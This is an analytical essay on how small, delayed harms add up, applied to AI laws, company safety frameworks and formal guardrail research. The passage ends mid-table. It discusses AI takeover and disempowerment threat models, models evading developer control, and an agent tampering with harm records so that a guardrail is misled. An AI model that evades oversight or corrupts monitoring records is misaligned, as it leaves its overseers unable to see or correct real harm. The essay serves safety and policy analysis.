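# Judging survivability when harms are diffuse, delayed and cumulative

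## What survivability means and how small harms add up

Many serious harms come from acts that look harmless one at a time. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes. The ecologist Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, pointed out that nobody planned this loss or had to decide whether to accept it. People converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses, each through a separate decision. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes if asked. The phrase "tyranny of small decisions" comes from the economist Alfred Kahn, whose 1966 example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. Most residents wanted to keep the train but went on travelling by car, bus and plane, and the town lost its service.

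Under a survivability criterion, a harm, or a risk of harm, is tolerable only if the people affected can still notice it, stop it and recover from it. This is a working definition, since the term has no settled meaning. Writers on risk express much the same idea with words such as "endurable", "recoverable" and "irretrievable".

The test is easy to apply to a factory fire because everyone can see the fire, firefighters can put it out, and the owner can rebuild. It is harder to apply to the marshes. The loss of one tract passes the test because the neighbours can see it, the town can refuse the next application, and nearly all of the marsh is still there. The loss of the two-hundredth tract passes on much the same reasoning. If each tract is judged separately, every loss passes the test, even as half the marsh disappears.

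### Failures that leave no second try

The survivability criterion comes from an argument about trial and error. People learned to manage earthquakes, epidemics and car accidents by living through many of them. Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that this method fails for a disaster that prevents further trials, because it leaves "no opportunity to learn from errors". He called a risk endurable if its victims can recover from the damage or cope with it, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them.

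The argument took a sharper form in the debate over AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals do not set them against people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in 2022 that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time it runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if alignment fails. Yudkowsky granted that researchers can gather information from weaker systems beforehand, but argued that they could not learn from a failure on that try because it would kill them.

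Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, counts any act that rests on an assumption as a critical try with respect to that assumption, if being wrong would be bad enough. Someone who sips from a bottle of water is making a critical try on the assumption that it holds no deadly poison, and would learn nothing from being wrong. Nobody worries about this because the assumption is almost certainly true, so the chance of failure matters as well as whether failure is irreversible. People also sometimes get very hard things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which engineers prepared for by working in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough for them to learn what they needed. The main question is therefore whether people can learn enough about the dangerous case from the safe ones.

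Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, answers no for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, arguing from engineering and war. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which collected in the feed lines during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, vacuum chambers to test in and an excellent grasp of the physics, but it could not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness on the ground.

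The probe shows that careful testing can miss something fatal, and the moon landing shows that testing can be enough. Neither shows how often that happens, and each side has picked the case that suits it. The two writers disagree about how much of what people learn in safe conditions carries over to dangerous ones, and no historical analogy will settle that question for a system nobody has built.

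Carlsmith and Yudkowsky also differ in emphasis on whether slowness helps, which matters more for harms that build up. Carlsmith distinguishes several ways AI systems could disempower humanity. A single system might do it alone, several might coordinate, or many might seek power independently, either within a short period or over a long one. The long version is the closest to a slow harm, and Carlsmith thinks it is easier to avoid than the short one because people have time to notice and correct each instance. They are more likely to have dealt with one system that escapes control before the next gets going if the gap is six months rather than a few days. Yudkowsky answers arguments from gradualness with the fall of France in 1940. German battalions crossed the border one after another, in a continuous process, and France still had no time to rebuild its fortifications between battalions.

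A slow harm is survivable if people notice and repair it faster than it grows, so its speed matters only relative to the speed of their response. Twenty years would have been plenty of time to save the marshes if someone had been responsible for the total damage.

### One event or many, and what has to survive

Much writing on the worst risks treats them as single events. The philosopher Toby Ord defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes this passage and contrasts it with a catastrophe that builds up from smaller disruptions. One of the four categories in Bostrom's older scheme, the "whimper", is a slow ending in which a technologically transformed civilisation drifts "gradually but irrevocably" away from everything people value.

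These views are closer than they look, because a slow process can contain a decisive moment, after which recovery is no longer possible. Ord's definition could pick out that moment even if the damage took decades to reach it, but the moment may pass without anyone noticing. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), which also finds no uniform usage of that term, gives an imagined example. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement forms to overthrow it. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI technology has already made the regime permanent. Everyone else rationally hopes for a recovery that cannot happen. Greaves would date the catastrophe from the takeover and treat a later discovery of the lock-in only as evidence that the catastrophe had already occurred. This is awkward for a survivability criterion, because people's confidence that they could still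 recover is weak evidence that they can.

Whether a harm is survivable also depends on what has to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's course, which could happen amid continued prosperity. Similarly, at smaller scales, a harm can take lives, remove a function (as when a lake becomes too polluted to drink from), or remove the ability to correct course.

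Yudkowsky's essay gives an example of the last. In November 1982 engineers sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years, to spare its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. After that no update could reach the lander, and every attempt to regain contact failed. Nobody died, and NASA could build other probes, so the loss was survivable for the agency. But the lander itself could not be recovered, because the mistake had disabled the one part that let engineers undo mistakes.

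When harms are slow, the ability to correct course needs the closest monitoring, because it can decline while lives and functions still seem unharmed. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how institutions might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, without any accident, until people can't realistically take them back. They add that delegation alone doesn't prove that people have lost this ability. People can still revise the arrangement as long as they keep real decision rights and some means of replacing the systems.

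### Three ways of adding up

A per-decision bound limits the harm, or the chance of harm, from any one act, product, dose or project. For example, a rule might block any action by an AI system if its estimated chance of harm is too high. A cumulative limit caps the total from all decisions over a stated period. Harm is diffuse when it falls on so many people, or comes from so many causes, that each share is small. It is delayed when it appears long after the act that caused it, and cumulative when separate contributions add up or interact. The marsh losses were diffuse and cumulative but hardly delayed, since anyone could see a tract once it was filled.

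Take repeated small chances first. Suppose each decision carries a probability $p$ of a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of getting through one decision safely is $1-p$, and the chance of getting through $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each decision independently has a probability $p = 0.001$ of an unsurvivable outcome, the chance of at least one such outcome is about 10% over a hundred decisions and about 63% over a thousand. To hold the total to 1% over a thousand decisions, the bound on $p$ must be about one in 100,000. If the decisions go on without end, no fixed bound above zero is low enough to guarantee that limit.

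No damage builds up in this case. After 999 lucky decisions, the world is as it was at the start and the safety record is spotless. The chance of a spotless record after all thousand decisions is 37%, so such a record would be poor evidence that the practice is safe. That figure assumes the risks are independent. If all thousand decisions instead rest on one shared assumption with a 0.1% chance of being false, the total risk stays at 0.1%. Someone who does not know how the risks are related can rely only on the upper bound $n \times p$, which here is 100%.

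A stock behaves differently. A stock is the amount of damage present at a given time, such as the pollutant in a lake; contributions raise it, and removal or repair lowers it. Odum observed that lakes rarely become overloaded with nutrients through any deliberate choice. They do so through one more sewage outfall, one more housing development, one more fertilised field. Let $n$ acts a year each add an amount $h$, and let a fraction $r$ of the stock disappear each year. Then

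$$S(t+1) = (1-r)\,S(t) + nh.$$

The stock stops growing when yearly removal, $rS$, equals yearly addition, $nh$, at $S = nh/r$. A hundred acts a year of 0.01 units each add one unit a year. The stock then levels off at 10 units if 10% of it disappears each year, and at 100 units if only 1% does. Starting from zero, the stock grows as follows in the two cases:

| After | 10% removed yearly | 1% removed yearly |
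|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 years | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 50 years | 9.9 | 39.5 |
| In the long run | 10 | 100 |

The early rows are worrying because after three years an observer with ordinary measuring equipment could hardly tell the two cases apart, although one is heading for ten times the damage of the other. The time between a decision and the moment when people can see its harm and act on it is called the feedback delay. Stopping is also slow to work. With 1% removal, a stock takes about 69 years to halve after the last contribution. A limit on the yearly total $nh$ limits the outcome, provided someone knows $r$, but a per-decision limit on $h$ does not, since halving the size of each act achieves nothing if the number of acts doubles.

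The last way harms add up involves a threshold, which here means a level above which harm rises sharply or becomes impossible to undo. The field also uses the word for a level below which there is no harm. Suppose that in the same lake, with 10% yearly removal, the organisms that clean the water die off above 8 units, so that removal drops to 1%. At a hundred acts a year, the stock passes 8 units in the sixteenth year, through an act no larger than any other. It then climbs towards 100 instead of levelling off at 10. Before the crossing, a limit of 80 acts a year would have kept the stock from ever passing the threshold. Afterwards, people have to cut to fewer than eight acts a year to bring it back down, and if removal stops altogether above the threshold, no cut is enough.

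Odum came to a similar view of real landscapes. The *A tribute to the late Virginia Coast Reserve LTER principal investigator*, from the LTER Network of long-term ecological research sites, describes his conviction that at some critical point one type of ecosystem fails and another replaces it. An ordinary disturbance usually determines when this happens, but Odum regarded it as the trigger, not the underlying cause. In the imaginary lake, a storm that washes in half a unit does no lasting harm when the stock is 2 but is ruinous when the stock is 7.6, and someone who investigated only the storm would mistake it for the underlying cause.

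### Why smaller losses do not prevent ruin

In 1903 the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced the basic model of how many small losses can ruin an insurer, and Harald Cramér brought the work back into print in the 1930s. The insurer starts with a reserve $u$ and collects premiums at a steady rate $c$. Claims arrive at random, on average $\lambda$ a year, with average size $m$. Ruin is the first moment when the reserve falls below zero. *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) states that premiums have to exceed average claims, $c > \lambda m$, or "eventual ruin is certain". *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives the chance of survival as zero for every starting reserve when $c$ is at or below $\lambda m$. Grigutis, Karbonskis and Šiaulys (2023), in *Ruin probability for renewal risk models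 with neutral net profit condition*, give a simplified proof that ruin is unavoidable when premiums exactly equal average claims.

The size of a single claim enters the condition only through the product $\lambda m$. An insurer with a reserve of 50, premiums of 100 a year and claims that average 101 a year in total lasts roughly 50 years on average, whether the yearly claims come as 101 losses of 1 or 10,100 losses of 0.01. The smaller losses make the date of ruin easier to predict but do not prevent it.

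Per-decision bounds, which limit the size of each loss, are still very valuable to an insurer whose income covers its losses, though they cannot save one whose income does not. When premiums exceed average claims, Lundberg's inequality puts a ceiling on the chance of ever being ruined, and the ceiling falls exponentially as the reserve grows. Suppose premiums run 10% above average claims and claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, with many small claims and a few large ones. A reserve worth 20 average claims then keeps the chance of ruin below about 16%, and one worth 50 keeps it below about 1%. If every claim were a tenth of the size and ten times as many arrived, the first reserve would be worth 200 average claims, and the ceiling would drop to about one in 80 million.

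For pollution or institutional damage, the rate of removal, repair and learning corresponds loosely to premium income. The comparison is too optimistic in one respect. Lundberg's insurer collects the same premiums however low its reserve falls, but the lake described above lost most of its ability to clean itself once the damage went far enough.

### Questions for any cumulative harm

Four questions follow for any harm that builds up from small acts.

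- Does the damage persist? If it clears quickly, the stock stays low and a bound on each act may do most of the work. At 1% removal a year, the same acts lead to ten times the damage that they would at 10%.
- Is there a threshold beyond which repair fails? In the lake, 80 acts a year were safe before the crossing and eight were too many after it, so the same limit can be ample or useless depending on when people adopt it.
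- Does evidence arrive in time? The answer compares the feedback delay with the time left before the damage becomes permanent. A long run of good results settles little when the danger is a repeated small chance, or a stock in its early years.
- Does the harm weaken the means of repair? Viking 1 lost its antenna and with it every later correction. In the Florida Everglades, Odum's other large example, canals, roads, retirement villages and wells together reduced the flow of water into the national park and made droughts and fires worse, and by 1982 Odum could not see how anyone would reverse it.

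## AI laws and company frameworks that count single incidents

Nobody in Connecticut or Massachusetts had the job of adding up the marsh losses. Many rules for the most powerful AI models leave a similar gap because they define the most serious harms by the size of a single event.

The clearest case is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which California enacted in September 2025. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk". In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage,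 "arising from a single incident". The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

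SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what large developers have to look for, and the law does not require them to examine anything else. Because the law does not cap harm, it is not strictly a per-decision bound.

### Sixty deaths in a day and sixty in ten years

Suppose a model gives a group expert help with a nerve agent, and the group releases it in a railway station and kills 60 people. A foreseeable risk of this is plainly catastrophic under SB 53. Now suppose instead that AI agents running without supervision break into hospital computers 60 times over ten years, and each break-in delays treatment for one patient, who dies. Every break-in is a cyberattack of the kind the law lists, and the death toll is the same, but no single incident comes near the threshold. The same would be true of 6,000 such break-ins. Even 200 break-ins that each killed 50 people, 10,000 in total,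 would not qualify, because the law requires more than 50 in a single incident.

A regulator might argue that 60 break-ins through the same flaw are one incident, since SB 53 does not define "incident" on its own. That argument would not help with harm from ordinary use. If people ask a model about their medicines and wrong doses kill 60 of them over ten years, those deaths would fall outside the law's definition even if they all happened on the same afternoon, because they involve no weapon, crime or escape from control.

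SB 53 also covers some smaller incidents. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, including any loss of control over a frontier model that causes a single death or injury. Some of the hospital break-ins might qualify if the agents had escaped their users' control. From January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and governor a yearly report with aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. This is the closest SB 53 comes to a running total, but no total triggers any further duty, and the dosage deaths would not be counted. A separate yearly review covers possible updates to the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not to its definition of catastrophic risk.

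New York has adopted California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary, gave the state's threshold in December 2025 as a "critical harm" of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. By April 2026 legislators had amended the act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a definition that uses California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and its phrase "single incident". The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment halved the number of casualties needed but did not add a count of slow harms.

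### OpenAI's test for harms that cannot be undone

Companies also write their own rules. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and guard against. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold is far higher than California's, but the harm does not have to come from one incident. If wrong doses killed 6,000 people over ten years, the total would be large enough.

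Size is only one of five criteria. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category", with regular testing and safeguards ready for when a model crosses a set level, if the risk is:

- *plausible*, so that someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- *measurable*, with tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- *severe*, on the scale just given;
- *net new*, meaning that people could not have brought about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
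- *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that the harm is felt immediately, or is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

The last criterion is close to a survivability criterion. Because of the "or" in it, a slow harm qualifies if nobody can remedy it, but not if people could repair it, however large it grows while they fail to do so. The marsh case would not have qualified for most of the twenty years, since the towns could have stopped at any time.

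The dosage deaths show a second difficulty, because the framework leaves unclear whether the "outcome" is an individual death or the continuing toll. An individual death meets the criterion because it is irremediable for the person who dies. The continuing toll does not meet it as long as somebody could notice the pattern and fix it, and the developer could correct the model's answers next week.

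It would be hard to show that a slow harm qualifies under OpenAI's framework. For a gradual decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, OpenAI would need a causal path from some capability to thousands of deaths or enormous economic loss. It would also need a test, run before release, whose score predicts a decline that takes years to appear. It would have to separate the effect of AI from what people could already do with the tools of 2021, when false claims were already common online. Finally, it would need grounds for thinking that no feasible measure could reverse the decline. This is the hardest requirement, because the best evidence that damage is irreversible is a series of failed attempts to repair it, which comes too late to be useful.

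OpenAI made AI self-improvement, the ability of a model to speed up AI research, a tracked category partly because the risk was "potentially irremediable". Capabilities might accelerate quickly, in ways that are hard to track and with consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI relied on a forecast here, since in April 2025 nobody had seen such an acceleration, let alone tried and failed to reverse one. But self-improvement did have a measurable threshold. One version of the upper level is a model that brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Whether a risk can be measured probably matters more than whether it is irreversible in determining which risks are tracked.

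OpenAI removed persuasion, a category in the earlier version, when it revised its framework. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without naming the criterion they fail, and that many of them need solutions at a systemic or societal level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other measures for handling them: the company's rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures are much better suited to an influence operation, whose operator can be banned, than to a drift in opinion across millions of ordinary conversations in which no user has broken a rule.

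The new version also created "research categories" for risks that do not yet meet the criteria but deserve work on measuring them. These include nuclear and radiological threats but not persuasion. That omission is harder to defend than persuasion's removal from the tracked list, since a risk that nobody can yet measure is an obvious candidate for research on measurement. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal at the time.

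### Small steps inside the framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also affects how small changes add up. If a model has not crossed the "High" capability threshold, fine-tuned versions of it, which have had extra training for a particular purpose, ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in capability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, though Fortune noted that he welcomed the update overall. The exemption is reasonable for any one version, but when there are hundreds, it relies on somebody recognising the unusual one without testing it.

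The other provision lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than that developer and judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would be judging each adjustment against a level of risk that the competitor had already raised. Each adjustment in a series could add little risk while the total kept rising.

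OpenAI is now revising the document. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) gave two reasons for urgency, which were a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) described the work as a rewrite of OpenAI's main security document. The announced changes concern monitoring, alignment and the containment of models during training. The new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. This quick feedback is useful for a break-in but does not help with a harm that takes years to become visible.

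### A second OpenAI framework, written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's law and the European Union's code for AI models. OpenAI (2026) explained on the day of release that its separate *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document uses California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but only as one example of the risks it includes. It covers four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, such as election interference or campaigns to sway public opinion.

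OpenAI's framework now covers manipulation again, but without the three tiers of capability, with examples, that it sets out for each of the other categories. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is reasonable, because how far a model manipulates people depends on who uses it, on whom and how often. A laboratory test cannot reproduce those conditions, just as NASA could not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in space. But monitoring can only find patterns that someone has decided to look for, and it cannot enforce a cumulative limit unless the framework specifies how much manipulation, over what period, would be too much, which it does not.

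### Europe's longer list of harms

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires measurable risk tiers for four specified risks, the same four that OpenAI's newer framework covers, and permits other criteria only for other risks. OpenAI's published framework therefore falls short of the code on manipulation, but it is only a public summary, and the version that goes to the EU's AI Office may contain more.

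The code's definition of a "systemic risk" does not require a minimum number of casualties or a single incident. The risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. An appendix lists examples that California's definition leaves out, including risks to public mental health, freedom of expression, privacy, economic security, the environment and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power. Developers must consider these when listing possible risks. After that, only the four specified risks are compulsory, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary. The developer analyses the other risks on its list and decides which ones its model poses.

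The same appendix lists speed, compounding and reversibility as "contributing" characteristics, which strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic but are not required. The case is stronger if the risk could outpace efforts to contain it, or if its effects would take extraordinary effort or time to repair. A harm that is both slow and repairable can therefore still qualify, whereas OpenAI's fifth criterion excludes it.

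The code uses "compounding" to describe a risk that can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction, so sixty unconnected dosage deaths do not compound in that sense. Its closest concept to accumulation is "reach-dependent", which describes risks that grow with a model's reach. The code also lists the number of people using the model as a source of risk. A wrong answer that harms one user in a million matters more when the model has a billion users, and the code does at least direct developers to consider that effect.

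Signatories must judge whether each risk is acceptable and whether the "overall systemic risk" is, and a "model" generally includes all the versions that together create the risk. But the overall judgment covers only the risks from a signatory's own models. If ten companies each contribute a tenth of some damage to public debate, each can reasonably find its own share acceptable even if the total is not.

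Company definitions also change quickly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares developers' frameworks with the code's list of risks. The five frameworks it dates, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are all dated between April and September 2025. They include version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Frequent revision is sensible when models improve this fast, but anyone adding up harm over ten years needs a definition that stays the same throughout, and company frameworks are unlikely to provide one.

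### Arguments over the narrow definition

The best argument for counting single incidents is that people can see them. After a nerve-agent attack, investigators can count the dead and trace the help the attackers had. Slow harm can be impossible to detect in death statistics. About three million people die in the United States each year, and even with a constant underlying death rate, chance would move that number by around 1,700 from one year to the next (the square root of three million, on the usual assumption that deaths are independent). Six extra deaths a year from bad medical advice would be undetectable, and 600 would be only about a third of the random variation. Waiting for the decade's total barely helps, since 6,000 extra deaths would be only slightly more than the random variation of about 5,500. Flu seasons, drugs and ageing also shift real death rates, making the extra deaths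 even harder to detect. A law that punished developers for such a total would be close to unenforceable unless investigators could trace the individual cases.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill than its successor, SB 53, in 2024. Legislators then weakened SB 53 further before it passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they responded to opponents by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A bill that held developers responsible for the state of public knowledge would probably not have passed more easily.

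Most of the other law that defenders can cite to fill the gap also takes one case at a time. A patient harmed by a wrong dose can sue, and regulators already deal with medicines, privacy, discrimination and unfair business practices. But a lawsuit compensates one patient and does not require anybody to find the other 59, or to check whether the same kind of error is happening with five other companies' models. Some environmental laws do require officials to consider combined effects, so assigning that job would not be new.

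California's legislators were also aware of the slower harms. The committee's analysis describes job losses, privacy risks and the danger of whole sectors relying on a few flawed models. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on how persuasive AI could "erode consensus reality" and weaken people's ability to solve problems together. This is one of the more worrying harms on the list because people would need that ability to repair the others. The analysis also sets out an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave it too late to act. For slow harms, a rule that covers only single incidents amounts to waiting, and it does little to ensure that anyone gathers the better evidence.

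It makes sense not to punish developers for a total that nobody can attribute to them, but slow harms are still worth counting. They disappear into ordinary variation, so people will fail to notice them unless someone looks, and survivability first requires noticing them. California could keep its threshold of 50 for the heavier duties and still have developers report smaller harms, including those from ordinary use, in a form that lets officials add them up across companies. The totals could go in the existing yearly incident report. Such reporting would cost money and produce many false alarms, and officials would have to decide which deaths to attribute to a chatbot's advice and which to an illness that would have killed the patient anyway.

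## Mathematical limits on each decision and on the total

Officials who try to count slow harms have to decide which deaths to blame on which cause. Mathematicians can skip that step by defining the harm and assuming a rule for how decisions produce it. They then prove how a limit on each decision affects the total. Most formal work on AI safety either limits single decisions or learns from them. Research on data privacy has a well-developed method for limiting the total, but the largest company among its early adopters reset the count every day.

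### A guardrail for single actions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and rejects it if the chance of harm is too high. Nobody knows the true chance, because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. The paper compares the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, where one member is right but nobody knows which. A vote fails if that member is in the minority. Using the most pessimistic member's estimate is safe, since the true risk can't be higher, but a large enough committee will include someone who expects disaster from every action, so the guardrail would reject them all.

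The guardrail therefore drops theories that the evidence has made implausible. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which observations raise or lower to give a posterior probability. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then rejects the action if any remaining theory gives a probability of harm above a limit $C$.

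Suppose three theories have posteriors of 70%, 20% and 10%, and under them the chance that an action causes harm is 1%, 5% and 60% respectively. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the third theory is excluded, the guardrail uses 5%, and the action passes a limit of $C = 10\%$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the third theory is included and the guardrail rejects the action. The average over all three theories is 7.7%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, despite a 10% posterior on a theory under which the chance of harm is 60%.

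Write $\tau^*$ for the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ for its prior probability, $p_t(a \mid \tau)$ for the harm probability that theory $\tau$ gives to action $a$ at time $t$, and $I_t^{\alpha}$ for the set of theories still in play. The main result, Proposition 4.5, is that if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p_t(a \mid \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in I_t^{\alpha}} p_t(a \mid \tau)$$

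for every action and every time. In words, the true risk is almost certainly no higher than the guardrail's estimate.

Because the true theory generates the evidence, the chance that its posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. While its posterior stays above that level, the true theory stays in the set, so the maximum over the set is at least the true theory's own estimate.

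The guarantee covers the whole run at once, so $\delta$ does not grow with the number of decisions. But each action that passes may carry a risk of up to $C$, and those risks add up.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a "bandit", a standard problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown rewards. Their version had ten arms and allowed up to 25 pulls. Each arm had ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features earned rewards. If a single reward exceeded a set level, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The most rewarding arms were therefore the most dangerous, imitating a business whose profits conflict with safety.

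They ran 10,000 episodes with several guardrails and several values of $C$. One guardrail cheated. It knew the hidden list, so its risk estimates were exact. With a small $C$ the agent almost never died under this guardrail, but at $C = 0.1$ it died often. A footnote gives the arithmetic, which is the formula for repeated small chances: 25 actions with a 10% risk each would kill the agent with probability $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. That is a ceiling, because many permitted actions are safer than the limit. Still, better prediction cannot help here, since the cheating guardrail made no errors. Only a lower limit can. To hold the total to 10% over 25 actions, the limit on each has to be

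$$1 - 0.9^{1/25} \approx 0.0042,$$

or about 0.4%, which is 24 times stricter than 10%. A guardrail that doesn't know the truth has to leave room for $\delta$ as well. If it allows 5% for the chance that its estimates fail and 5% for the actions themselves, the limit per action drops to about 0.2%.

The results for the real guardrail depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, it rejected nearly everything, so the agent survived but earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged over the theories. The theorem's guarantee applies only when $\alpha$ is so close to 0 that the agent can hardly act. The hidden list had $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally likely versions, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about one in 20,000, and any $\alpha$ above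 about one in 1,000 carries no guarantee.

A separate test checked the guardrail's risk estimates by letting the agent choose arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. Even with a large $\alpha$, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires. But it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%. The overall rate of overestimation was driven by less dangerous actions, so judging the guardrail by that rate alone would miss its failures on the actions that mattered most.

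### If the true theory is missing

These limits all assume that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned critique, argues that this assumption is close to circular, because checking that some theory in the set models the world well enough to predict harm is much the same task as checking that the system is safe. If the assumption fails, the theorem guarantees nothing.

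The charge of circularity is slightly overstated, because a designer can include the true theory without knowing which one it is by including a great many theories. But each added theory takes prior probability from the others. With a million equally likely theories instead of 1,024, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below one in 20 million, and the guardrail would retain many more alarming theories. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution among their open questions.

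They also raise a problem that matters more for slow harms. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records harm. No evidence can separate the two as long as the records are accurate. Once the recording system fails, the evidence starts to favour the theory about records, and the guardrail may end up preventing recorded harm rather than actual harm. They suggest counting tampering with the records as a harm in its own right, so that the guardrail tries to block the first instance. This would help against an agent that sets out to deceive, but it would help less if monitoring declined because nobody renewed its funding.

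The guardrail could in principle enforce a cumulative limit, because the designer may define harm as almost anything with a yes or no answer. For the imaginary lake with its threshold at 8 units of pollution, the designer could define harm as "the stock passes 8 units" and feed in the current stock before each decision. The guardrail would then reject the act that would push the stock past 8 units, provided somebody measures the stock.

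### Why average error can vanish while total risk does not

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the total into the agent's goal. By catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. At step $t$ the agent faces a situation $x_t$, takes an action $y_t$, and avoids catastrophe with probability $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

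$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

and the agent tries to make this product as large as possible. The steps need not be independent, since each probability already takes the past into account.

Most of the theory of online learning, in which a system learns while it acts, instead uses a sum called regret, the gap between the learner's total reward and the total a good reference policy would have earned. A learner counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, $T$, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. This standard makes sense when later successes can make up for earlier mistakes, but a surgical robot can't make up for a death by operating well the next day.

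Suppose an agent runs for $T$ steps and takes the same small risk at each, and its designers set that risk lower for longer runs. In every row below, the risk per step shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

| Risk at each step | Total risk, $T = 100$ | Total risk, $T = 10{,}000$ |
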